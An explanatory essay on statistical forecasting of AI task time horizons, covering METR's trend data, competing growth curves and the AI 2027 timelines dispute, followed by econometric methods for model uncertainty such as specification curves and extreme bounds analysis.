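In the reanalysis, the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. The analyst assumed that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random amount, because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability was assumed to follow a smooth curve over release dates. If ability rises linearly on this scale, the time horizon grows exponentially. The linear fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

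The analyst then swapped the straight line for other shapes and calculated when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years.

| Ability over time | Parameters in the curve | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
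| Power law (faster or slower) | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating (levels off) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month horizon 10 months apart and the 125-year horizon 31 months apart. The intervals are also too narrow, as the analyst admits, because the model treats human completion times as exactly known.

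The power law can bend upwards or downwards. The fitted curve bent upwards, so within that family the data did not support growth slower than exponential. But the saturating curve, which does slow down, fitted as well as the rest. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data were uninformative about it.

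### What the fit score measures

The analyst compared the curves using a score called ELPD-LOO (expected log predictive density with leave-one-out cross-validation). Computing it means hiding one result, such as one system's record on one task, fitting the model to all the others, and recording the probability that the fitted model gives to the hidden result. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities after each result has been hidden in turn. A model that gave 70% to what happened adds ln 0.7, or −0.36, to its score, and one that gave 90% adds −0.11. An extra parameter that only fits noise doesn't help, because the hidden result played no part in the fit.

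The scores of the best and worst of the four curves differed by about 6 points, which corresponds to odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, so about 15 systems produce more than 3,000 results, and 6 points is only about 0.002 per result. That is roughly the difference between giving an outcome a 70% probability and giving it 70.1%. The results also aren't independent evidence about the shape of the trend, because the trend runs through only about 15 systems. One or two unusually good systems could shift the score by 6 points.

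The bigger problem is that the score mostly measures how well the model handles the tasks, which all four versions do in the same way. When one result is hidden, the same system's results on a couple of hundred other tasks remain, and these largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is used. The hidden results also come from the same years as the rest. A test closer to forecasting would hide the newest systems, fit the curves to the older ones, and score the predictions. Even that would check the curves only a few months ahead, and the disagreement is about 2029 and after.

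One of METR's researchers objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit that longer record best. The analyst refitted all the models to the combined data. Their scores then differed by at most about 3 points, and none of the smooth curves fit the kink in 2024 well.

The same exchange included a disagreement about how long the horizon is. A system with an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task averages less than that on one-hour tasks picked at random, because they vary in difficulty. If half are 2 units harder than typical and half 2 units easier (with a = 1), it has a 35% chance on the harder ones and 97% on the easier ones, for an average of 66%. Allowing for this, the analyst put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. METR's researchers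 replied that their simpler method already absorbs much of the effect, and the analyst withdrew the statement that METR had measured only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times are guesses.

This spread is wide for a single quantity, but it affects the dates less than the shape of the curve does. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon (at 80% success) by 20 months on the linear curve and 10 months on the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve delays it by about three years.

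### A plateau that did not arrive

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's data to argue for a slowdown. The paper fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens, to the 15 systems that had led the field when released, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

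Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in plain time, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of time. In plain time, an estimate of 3 seconds for GPT-2's half-second horizon is off by only 2.5 seconds, while an estimate 10% away from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is off by 14 minutes. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

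Their curve predicts a ceiling that later measurements can test, because a sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons for the systems on either side of the inflection date: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve passes near these values, its ceiling is between 3 and 3¾ hours.

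The simple sigmoid proved wrong within months. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured before the paper appeared in February 2026, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. On its own that was weak evidence, since the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of that interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

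Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced in 2024. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its inflection, and then levels off. Their fit put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026. It tracked METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fell below it. Measured horizons instead rose above the exponential. Cotra had calculated that the long-run exponential pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the November figure is about twice that.

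The fitted curves failed, but the idea behind them is hard to refute, because Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless a new breakthrough arrives, and anyone can explain continued growth by saying that one did. They presented the paper as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was plausible.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its accompanying timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model assigned 45% probability to a superexponential (faster than exponential) curve, in which each doubling of the 80% horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started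 at 15 minutes, and its first doubling took 4.5 months.

That June the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model's code and objected above all to this curve, which reaches infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever horizon it starts from. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the curve reaches it in about 34 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion therefore adds 11 months, whereas at a constant 4.5 months per doubling it would add more than 13 years.

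titotal, a computational physicist, also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. One of them reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. To press the point, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them. The two thresholds below are the 80% horizons that two of the model's authors thought a superhuman coder would need.

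| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid 2026 | mid 2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | mid 2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid 2027 | mid 2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid 2029 | mid 2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth stalls at 10 hours | never | never |

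Some of these have since failed. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the first two rows were wrong by a factor of around 80. METR's long-run exponential was too slow. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025 gives about one hour by May 2026. The other three are harder to dismiss, and their forecasts still range from mid 2027 to never.

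AI 2027's superexponential curve does much better without the added speed-up from AI research. It gives 3.2 hours for May 2026, and a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time gives 3.1, which matches the measured value. Fifteen months of new data, during which systems improved twelvefold, therefore don't show which curve is right. By November 2028, the superexponential curve is at infinity and the exponential is at about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

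*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project's full reply from December 2025, agrees that many lines fit the data. It also acknowledges a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research speed, which titotal found by running the model backwards and getting implausibly slow progress in 2022. Fixing the bug made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder nine months later. With further corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and from the project itself, Lifland's median in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

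They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45% weight. They answered the point about the starting horizon by saying that the doubling time depends on the level of capability, not the calendar date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. That deals with the nanosecond puzzle, but it isn't evidence that the curve bends upwards.

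They relied on two arguments for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The first is that horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives at a finite level of effective compute, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between them. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

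The first argument gives strong support for where the curve ends but weak support for when it starts to bend. The authors allow that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they think this unlikely. To quantify the second argument, Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He found each doubling 7% easier than the last when comparing hours with weeks, and 30% easier when comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 64 months at 7% and in 15 months at 30%. The authors chose 8% for their next model and said they were highly uncertain about it.

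According to a note on the limits of time horizons by one of the main researchers behind METR's original paper, this one number can move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050 in the AI Futures Project's later model. The researcher agreed that the horizon should eventually grow superexponentially but said there was little data on how. He also pointed out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take humans months involve other people. It isn't clear, then, what a three-year horizon would mean.

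### How soon new data could decide

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and has just begun a doubling that takes 3.6 months. The table compares steady doubling with the AI Futures Project's 8%, applied to calendar time for simplicity.

| Months ahead | Steady doubling | Each doubling 8% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 hours | 530 hours | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 2,800 hours | 2.2 |
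| 24 | 4,100 hours | 22,600 hours | 5.6 |

The METR researcher estimates that the error in a single horizon measurement has historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and it has grown since. The curves would not clearly separate until the second half of 2028. By then the accelerating curve would have passed a working year, the length Kokotajlo requires for an Automated Coder (though at 80% success), and METR would need reliable tests with tasks thousands of hours long. If AI is on the faster curve, it could reach the milestone before we could tell which curve it was on.

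A curve that levels off is easier to test, because one system well above the ceiling would refute it. But its supporters can always propose a higher ceiling.

Predictions tied to a cause are more useful because they can be proved wrong sooner. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth of 10x a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in November's report, so the slowdown had not come by then. Data from 2027 will test the rest of the prediction.

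Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some harder-to-check work. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap would only delay the milestones by about five doublings, but Naam found that the gap was growing, which suggests that the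 real-world trend is slower.

These findings raise a doubt about the scale itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that telling whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Fithian's results imply, for example, that a steadily improving system would pass quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down.

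Better data on human completion times would help too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time. METR has the records needed to settle this.

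The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from inside AI companies, because a feedback loop would speed up research there before it changed any public trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

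## What does searching through specifications do to a forecast?

When several curves fit the same measurements about equally well, an analyst usually reports only one of them. A specification is one complete set of modelling choices (variables, functional form, data and sample), and a specification search means trying several and choosing one based on the results. An analyst who does this reports too little uncertainty, although the practice is not dishonest and may be unavoidable when the data are messy.

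### Reporting one model out of many

The economist Edward Leamer set out the problem in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, he traced it to his time as a graduate student at Michigan. The economics faculty there taught statistical theory on the top floor that assumed economists knew the right model before they saw any data, while the same faculty were searching for a model of the economy in the basement.

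A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the analyst collected new data and fitted the same model again. It leaves out the chance that new data would have led the analyst to a different model. As a result, according to the economics site Econlib (2007), standard errors are too low and researchers greatly exaggerate the significance of their results.

Suppose the true effect is zero and each specification gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 1. The analyst reports the largest estimate, with the usual 95% interval of 1.96 on either side.

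| Specifications tried | Average reported estimate | How often the "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |

Real specifications share the same data, so their estimates are correlated, and the damage from searching through them builds up more slowly than it would if the estimates were independent. A forecaster who keeps adjusting a model until its date looks sensible runs a similar search. The resulting forecast will be close to what the forecaster already believed, and its interval will not reflect the versions that gave other dates.

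Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, split an estimate's uncertainty into sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, and misspecification uncertainty, which doesn't. He imagined a room of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers and getting an average of 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but if the error comes mainly from the rulers, the answer would hardly improve without a better instrument, such as a micrometer. Leamer also showed that the data contain no information about the size of the misspecification error, so the analyst has to judge it. Similarly, METR could double its number of tasks and estimate the doubling time more precisely without learning whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

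### Forking paths

An analyst can get into the same trouble with a single test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguished "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a subtler habit. The researcher runs only one reasonable analysis, but chooses it after looking at the data and would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. The p-value is still calculated as if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data showed.

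Their example is a study comparing how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths test when its questions concern health care and when they concern the military. The researcher can explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Either finding would support the original hypothesis, and the researcher would sincerely report having tested it only once.

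Similarly, an analyst who notices that AI time horizons have grown faster recently might fit a line only to systems released since 2023. The 80% horizon would then reach 2,000 hours in late 2029, at METR's 131-day doubling time for that period, rather than in May 2031, at its 196-day doubling time for the whole record. The statistical interval around the 131-day figure doesn't account for the analyst having chosen 2023 after seeing the data. Lifland's blind estimate of how much easier each doubling gets was a precaution against this kind of bias.

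### Many analysts, one data set

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much results can vary between analysts who have no incentive to search for a particular one. They gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data and asked each team whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, and two raters had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

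The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

The full range of estimates makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The team with the highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so its estimate was almost uninformative. Fifteen of the 29 estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. The narrow intervals are more worrying. One team's ran from 1.00 to 1.03 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72, so at least one of them misses the true value by many times its own width.

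Silberzahn and colleagues tried to explain the spread and mostly failed. The teams' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their results. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. Committing to an analysis in advance, the usual remedy for forking paths, would not have reduced the spread, because each team could have committed to a different one.

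In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams with 161 researchers in total used the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's workflow and expected this to explain much more of the variation than earlier studies had, but the teams' design choices explained "very little" of it. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports a similar case in brain imaging, where 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of scans and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

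Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration teams had not really tested one hypothesis. They could choose among six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration, so it would be surprising if their results had not varied. Much of the variation also came from different models run by the same team, and most estimates were close to zero, in line with the study the teams were revisiting. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had set out to imitate the usual situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem to suit it.

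Engzell's objection applies to AI timelines too, so a fair test of how much the modelling matters would have to fix the milestone first.

### Running every defensible specification

Requiring analysts to list everything they tried is not enough. Leamer called this "transparency without accountability", because a reader who learns that the analyst tried 40 models still can't adjust the result. Two newer methods show how the result depends on the analyst's choices. The psychologist Sara Steegen and three colleagues, including Gelman, proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, and Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published the specification curve in 2020. Silberzahn and colleagues recommended both to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

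The methods overlap heavily, and an analyst can combine them as follows:

1. List every choice in the analysis and the defensible options for each. Every option has to be a valid way of answering the same question.
2. Form all the combinations, and drop those that make no sense or duplicate another.
3. Run them all.
4. Plot the results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that shows which options produced each one.
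5. Test the whole set together. For an effect such as the one in the red-card study, the analyst shuffles the key variable at random so that any true effect disappears, reruns every specification, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone gives results as strong as the real ones.

Steegen's group applied the approach to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their politics and religion, and found that the published results depended on arbitrary decisions about how to process the data. Gelman and Loken also criticised this study. Simonsohn and his co-authors examined a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and found that only a small fraction of reasonable specifications supported it.

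The first four steps also work for forecasts. One example is the simple time-horizon forecast of an Automated Coder, starting from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. The options below all come from METR or the AI Futures Project. METR's two doubling times are for the 50% horizon, and the table uses them on the assumption that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Shape of growth | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
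|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Steady | 37 | 44 |
| 4 months | Each doubling 8% shorter | 27 | 30 |
| 131 days | Steady | 40 | 47 |
| 131 days | Each doubling 8% shorter | 29 | 32 |
| 196 days | Steady | 60 | 70 |
| 196 days | Each doubling 8% shorter | 43 | 48 |

The 12 results range from 27 to 70 months, or August 2028 to March 2032, with a median in late 2029. Switching from a four-month to a 196-day doubling time delays the milestone by at least 16 months. Changing the shape of growth moves it by 10 to 22 months, and changing the required horizon moves it by 3 to 10 months. The fifth step doesn't carry over, because it shuffles data to simulate a zero effect, and a forecast date has no equivalent.

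### The trouble with bad specifications

A grid of every combination can include many bad models. *The Logic of Robustness Testing*, a chapter in a textbook on social-science methods, raises this objection to Leamer's sensitivity analyses and to averaging over millions of models. The chapter recommends choosing the best available model as a baseline, replacing one doubtful assumption at a time with a plausible alternative, and reporting each comparison separately. An average could hide that a result holds under most changes but fails under one.

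The table above has this problem because it includes METR's 196-day rate, and AI systems have improved much faster than that in recent years. If the analyst drops that rate as out of date, the latest result moves from March 2032 to April 2030 and the range shrinks by more than half, from 43 months to 20.

Supporters can reply that their methods admit only defensible options. That helps only if people agree on what is defensible, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the red-card study, experts' ratings of each analysis were almost uncorrelated with its estimate, so removing the lower-rated analyses would not have narrowed the spread much. The immigration experiment may be different. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reanalysed its 1,253 models and found that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects than teams against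 it. Teams with strong views on either side also used methods that other participants rated lower. But according to *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, a comment on the published version, the link between views and estimates depends on a coding error.

Changing one assumption at a time misses interactions between assumptions. For example, raising the required horizon from one year to three adds 3 months under fast, accelerating growth and 10 months under slow, steady growth. This approach also lets authors choose alternatives that won't overturn their baseline result. The same chapter reports a survey of leading political science journals in which about half of the articles that mentioned robustness tests did not show the results, and the vast majority did not justify their choice of tests.

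### METR varies its own choices

In March 2026 Alexander Barry applied much of this approach to time horizons in a research note for METR. METR's standard model gives an AI system's chance of success on a task that takes humans a time t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the system's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each system. The 80% horizon follows from them as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 1 gives 3 hours.

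The model predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real systems sometimes fail them. Failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as failing one with a predicted 50% chance, so a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter. Because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, this flattening raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

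Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, by counting all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although its record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to the standard curve. Some made all systems share one slope, or capped the chance of success at 99.5%. Others used curves with thicker tails, or smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other systems varied less, because those systems were further than Opus 4.6 from the limit of the task set.

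Barry compared the fits by leaving out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitting the curves to the rest and scoring their predictions for the missing family. The shared-slope curve did best on both scoring measures, but several others, including the standard model, came close. Fithian and Drew Nguyen later used the shared-slope curve as their baseline and found that a curve with a common bend scored better on all 12 of their measures. For the most capable systems, though, the fits were nearly identical.

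The curve was not the most important choice. Barry's estimates of how much each choice can change the 50% horizon of recent systems were:

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others |
| Alternative success curves | Up to 35% lower |
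| Correcting for errors in human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few public AI research engineering tasks, on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few can change the headline number a lot.

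These choices matter less for dates than they might seem to, because a factor of 1.5 in the horizon is 0.6 of a doubling, or about two and a half months at Kokotajlo's pace. But most of the adjustments cut the newest systems' horizons more than the older ones', which also makes the trend look slower. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 35 months later, which implies a doubling time of 4.7 months. When Barry used only private tasks and corrected for errors in human times, the standard model gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. That raises the doubling time to about 5.5 months, which would delay a milestone nine doublings away by seven or eight months. This is a crude calculation from two systems, but each adjustment behind it is reasonable.

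### A specification curve for a whole timeline

A timeline model contains all of these measurement choices and adds larger ones. A modest specification curve for the date of an Automated Coder would have to vary at least the following:

| Choice | Possible options |
|---|---|
| Quantity to extrapolate | Time horizon, coding uplift, AI company revenue |
| Data used for the trend | Since 2019, since 2023, since 2024 |
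| Tasks counted | All, private only |
| Success curve | Separate slopes, shared slope |
| Shape of growth | Levels off, exponential, faster than exponential |
| Level required for the milestone | Lower, higher |
| Speed-up from AI doing AI research | None, moderate, strong |

Changing the AI Futures Model's parameters doesn't change its equations, so the specification curve would also have to switch equations on and off. For example, it could run the model with and without the August change that delayed the effect of better algorithms until the next training run. Each specification would produce a distribution, so the plot would need to show medians and 80% intervals, with a separate place for specifications in which the milestone never arrives.

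Some combinations would be hard to judge. A curve that grows faster than exponentially may already include the effect of AI on AI research, so adding a separate speed-up could count that effect twice. Forecasters who disagree about this would build different grids, so it would be better for several teams to propose options, ideally before any of them have seen the resulting dates.

The grid above has 648 combinations. If the data period, the tasks and the success curve matter only for time horizons, most of the uplift and revenue combinations are duplicates. Removing them leaves 252 combinations, 216 of which use time horizons. The plot's median would then mostly reflect the time-horizon method, which would count six times as much as uplift and revenue together only because it involves more choices.

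## What do extreme bounds reveal?

Extreme bounds analysis reports the lowest and highest estimates across a defined set of specifications. These are the two ends of a specification curve, and unlike its middle, they don't depend on how many specifications each method supplies. Economists have used extreme bounds analysis mostly to study why some countries grow faster than others, and their disputes about it also apply to AI timelines.

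### The test in its original setting

Leamer designed the method for regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes when one variable changes and the others in the equation stay fixed. That estimate is the variable's coefficient. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, write the usual equation as

Y = αM + βF + γZ + u

Y is the outcome, such as a country's growth rate, and F is the variable of interest, such as its openness to trade. M stands for standard controls that appear in every regression, such as the country's initial income. Z stands for up to three doubtful controls, which may or may not belong in the equation, and u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The analyst then takes these steps:

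1. Collect a pool of doubtful controls from earlier research.
2. Run the regression with every combination of up to three of them. A pool of 20 gives 1,351 regressions.
3. In each regression, calculate β minus two standard errors and β plus two standard errors.
4. Take the lowest of these numbers as the lower extreme bound and the highest as the upper one.
5. Call the result fragile if the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, and robust if they lie on the same side.

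Suppose three regressions give coefficients of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The bounds are −0.1 and 1.2, so the result is fragile, although all three estimates are positive and two are statistically significant.

A single regression can therefore determine whether a finding is judged robust. Adding a specification can widen the bounds but never narrow them. In *ExtremeBounds*, a guide to software for the method, Hlavac (2016) warns that analysts who run only a random sample of the regressions to save time will tend to get bounds that are too narrow.

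### Leamer's case for bounds

In his 1983 article, Leamer argued that an analyst's choice of variables is an opinion, and often a whimsical one. Published papers already showed how adding or dropping a few variables changed an estimate, but these comparisons covered a tiny part of the possible assumptions. He wanted researchers to report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions, summarizing this as "The mapping is the message." If assumptions that a reader might reasonably hold lead to radically different conclusions, the researcher should withhold judgment or find reasons to narrow the set of assumptions.

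Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. The data covered 44 American states in 1950, 35 of which carried out executions. A regression with all the variables implied that each additional execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five people who disagreed about which variables had to be in the equation, each of whom would allow any of the others to be left out.

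| Imagined analyst | Variables that must stay in | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Chances of conviction and execution, time served | −23 | −1 |
| Rational maximizer | The same, plus economic conditions | −16 | −10 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chances of conviction and execution | −29 | 2 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −26 | 12 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17 | 4 |

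Each estimate is the change in murders per execution, so a negative number means deterrence. Only the first two people can conclude that executions deter murder. These bounds leave out sampling error. If Leamer had widened them by two standard errors, as later economists did, all five ranges would have included zero, because every set includes the regression with all the variables, whose own interval runs from −27 to 1.

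Leamer knew that an analyst cannot vary every assumption and has to work within a "horizon", a limited set of possibilities. There is no formal way to know "what inferential monsters lurk" beyond it. The bounds describe only the specifications the analyst thought to include.

### Allowing any linear restriction

When analysts find extreme bounds by running regressions with and without each doubtful variable, the bounds depend on how they define those variables. Suppose the doubtful controls are male and female school enrolment. One economist tries both, either and neither. Another does the same with female enrolment and the gap between male and female enrolment, which together contain the same information. When the second economist keeps the gap and drops female enrolment, the regression forces the two enrolment rates to have equal and opposite effects, a restriction the first economist never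 tried. The two can therefore get different bounds from the same data.

Leamer's more general version removes this problem. It finds the most extreme estimates possible when any linear homogeneous restrictions on the doubtful coefficients are allowed (Leamer 2018, *Extreme Bounds Analysis*). Such a restriction requires some weighted sum of the coefficients to equal zero. Leaving out a variable is the special case in which its own coefficient equals zero, so the general bounds are at least as wide as those from the simpler search.

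There are infinitely many such restrictions, but the analyst needs only two regressions, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none. Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2008 paper for the US Federal Reserve, gives the formula:

(b₁ + b₀)/2 ± ½ √( [s₁² − (v₁/v₀) s₀²] × q × F )

Here b₁, s₁ and v₁ are the coefficient of interest, its standard error and the residual variance when all the doubtful variables are included, and b₀, s₀ and v₀ are the same quantities when all of them are excluded. There are q doubtful variables, and F is the standard statistic for testing whether they can all be dropped. If dropping them hardly worsens the fit, F is small and the bounds are narrow.

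### Four million regressions about growth

By the early 1990s, economists had published dozens of variables that seemed to explain why some countries grow faster than others. Ross Levine and David Renelt tested these findings in 1992, in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*. They used initial income, the investment rate, secondary-school enrolment and population growth as standard controls, and added up to three doubtful variables at a time. Very few variables remained robustly related to growth, one of them being the share of investment in national income. Economic policy as a whole seemed to matter, but almost no single measure of policy had a strong relationship with growth that was independent of the others, as one would expect if the measures overlap.

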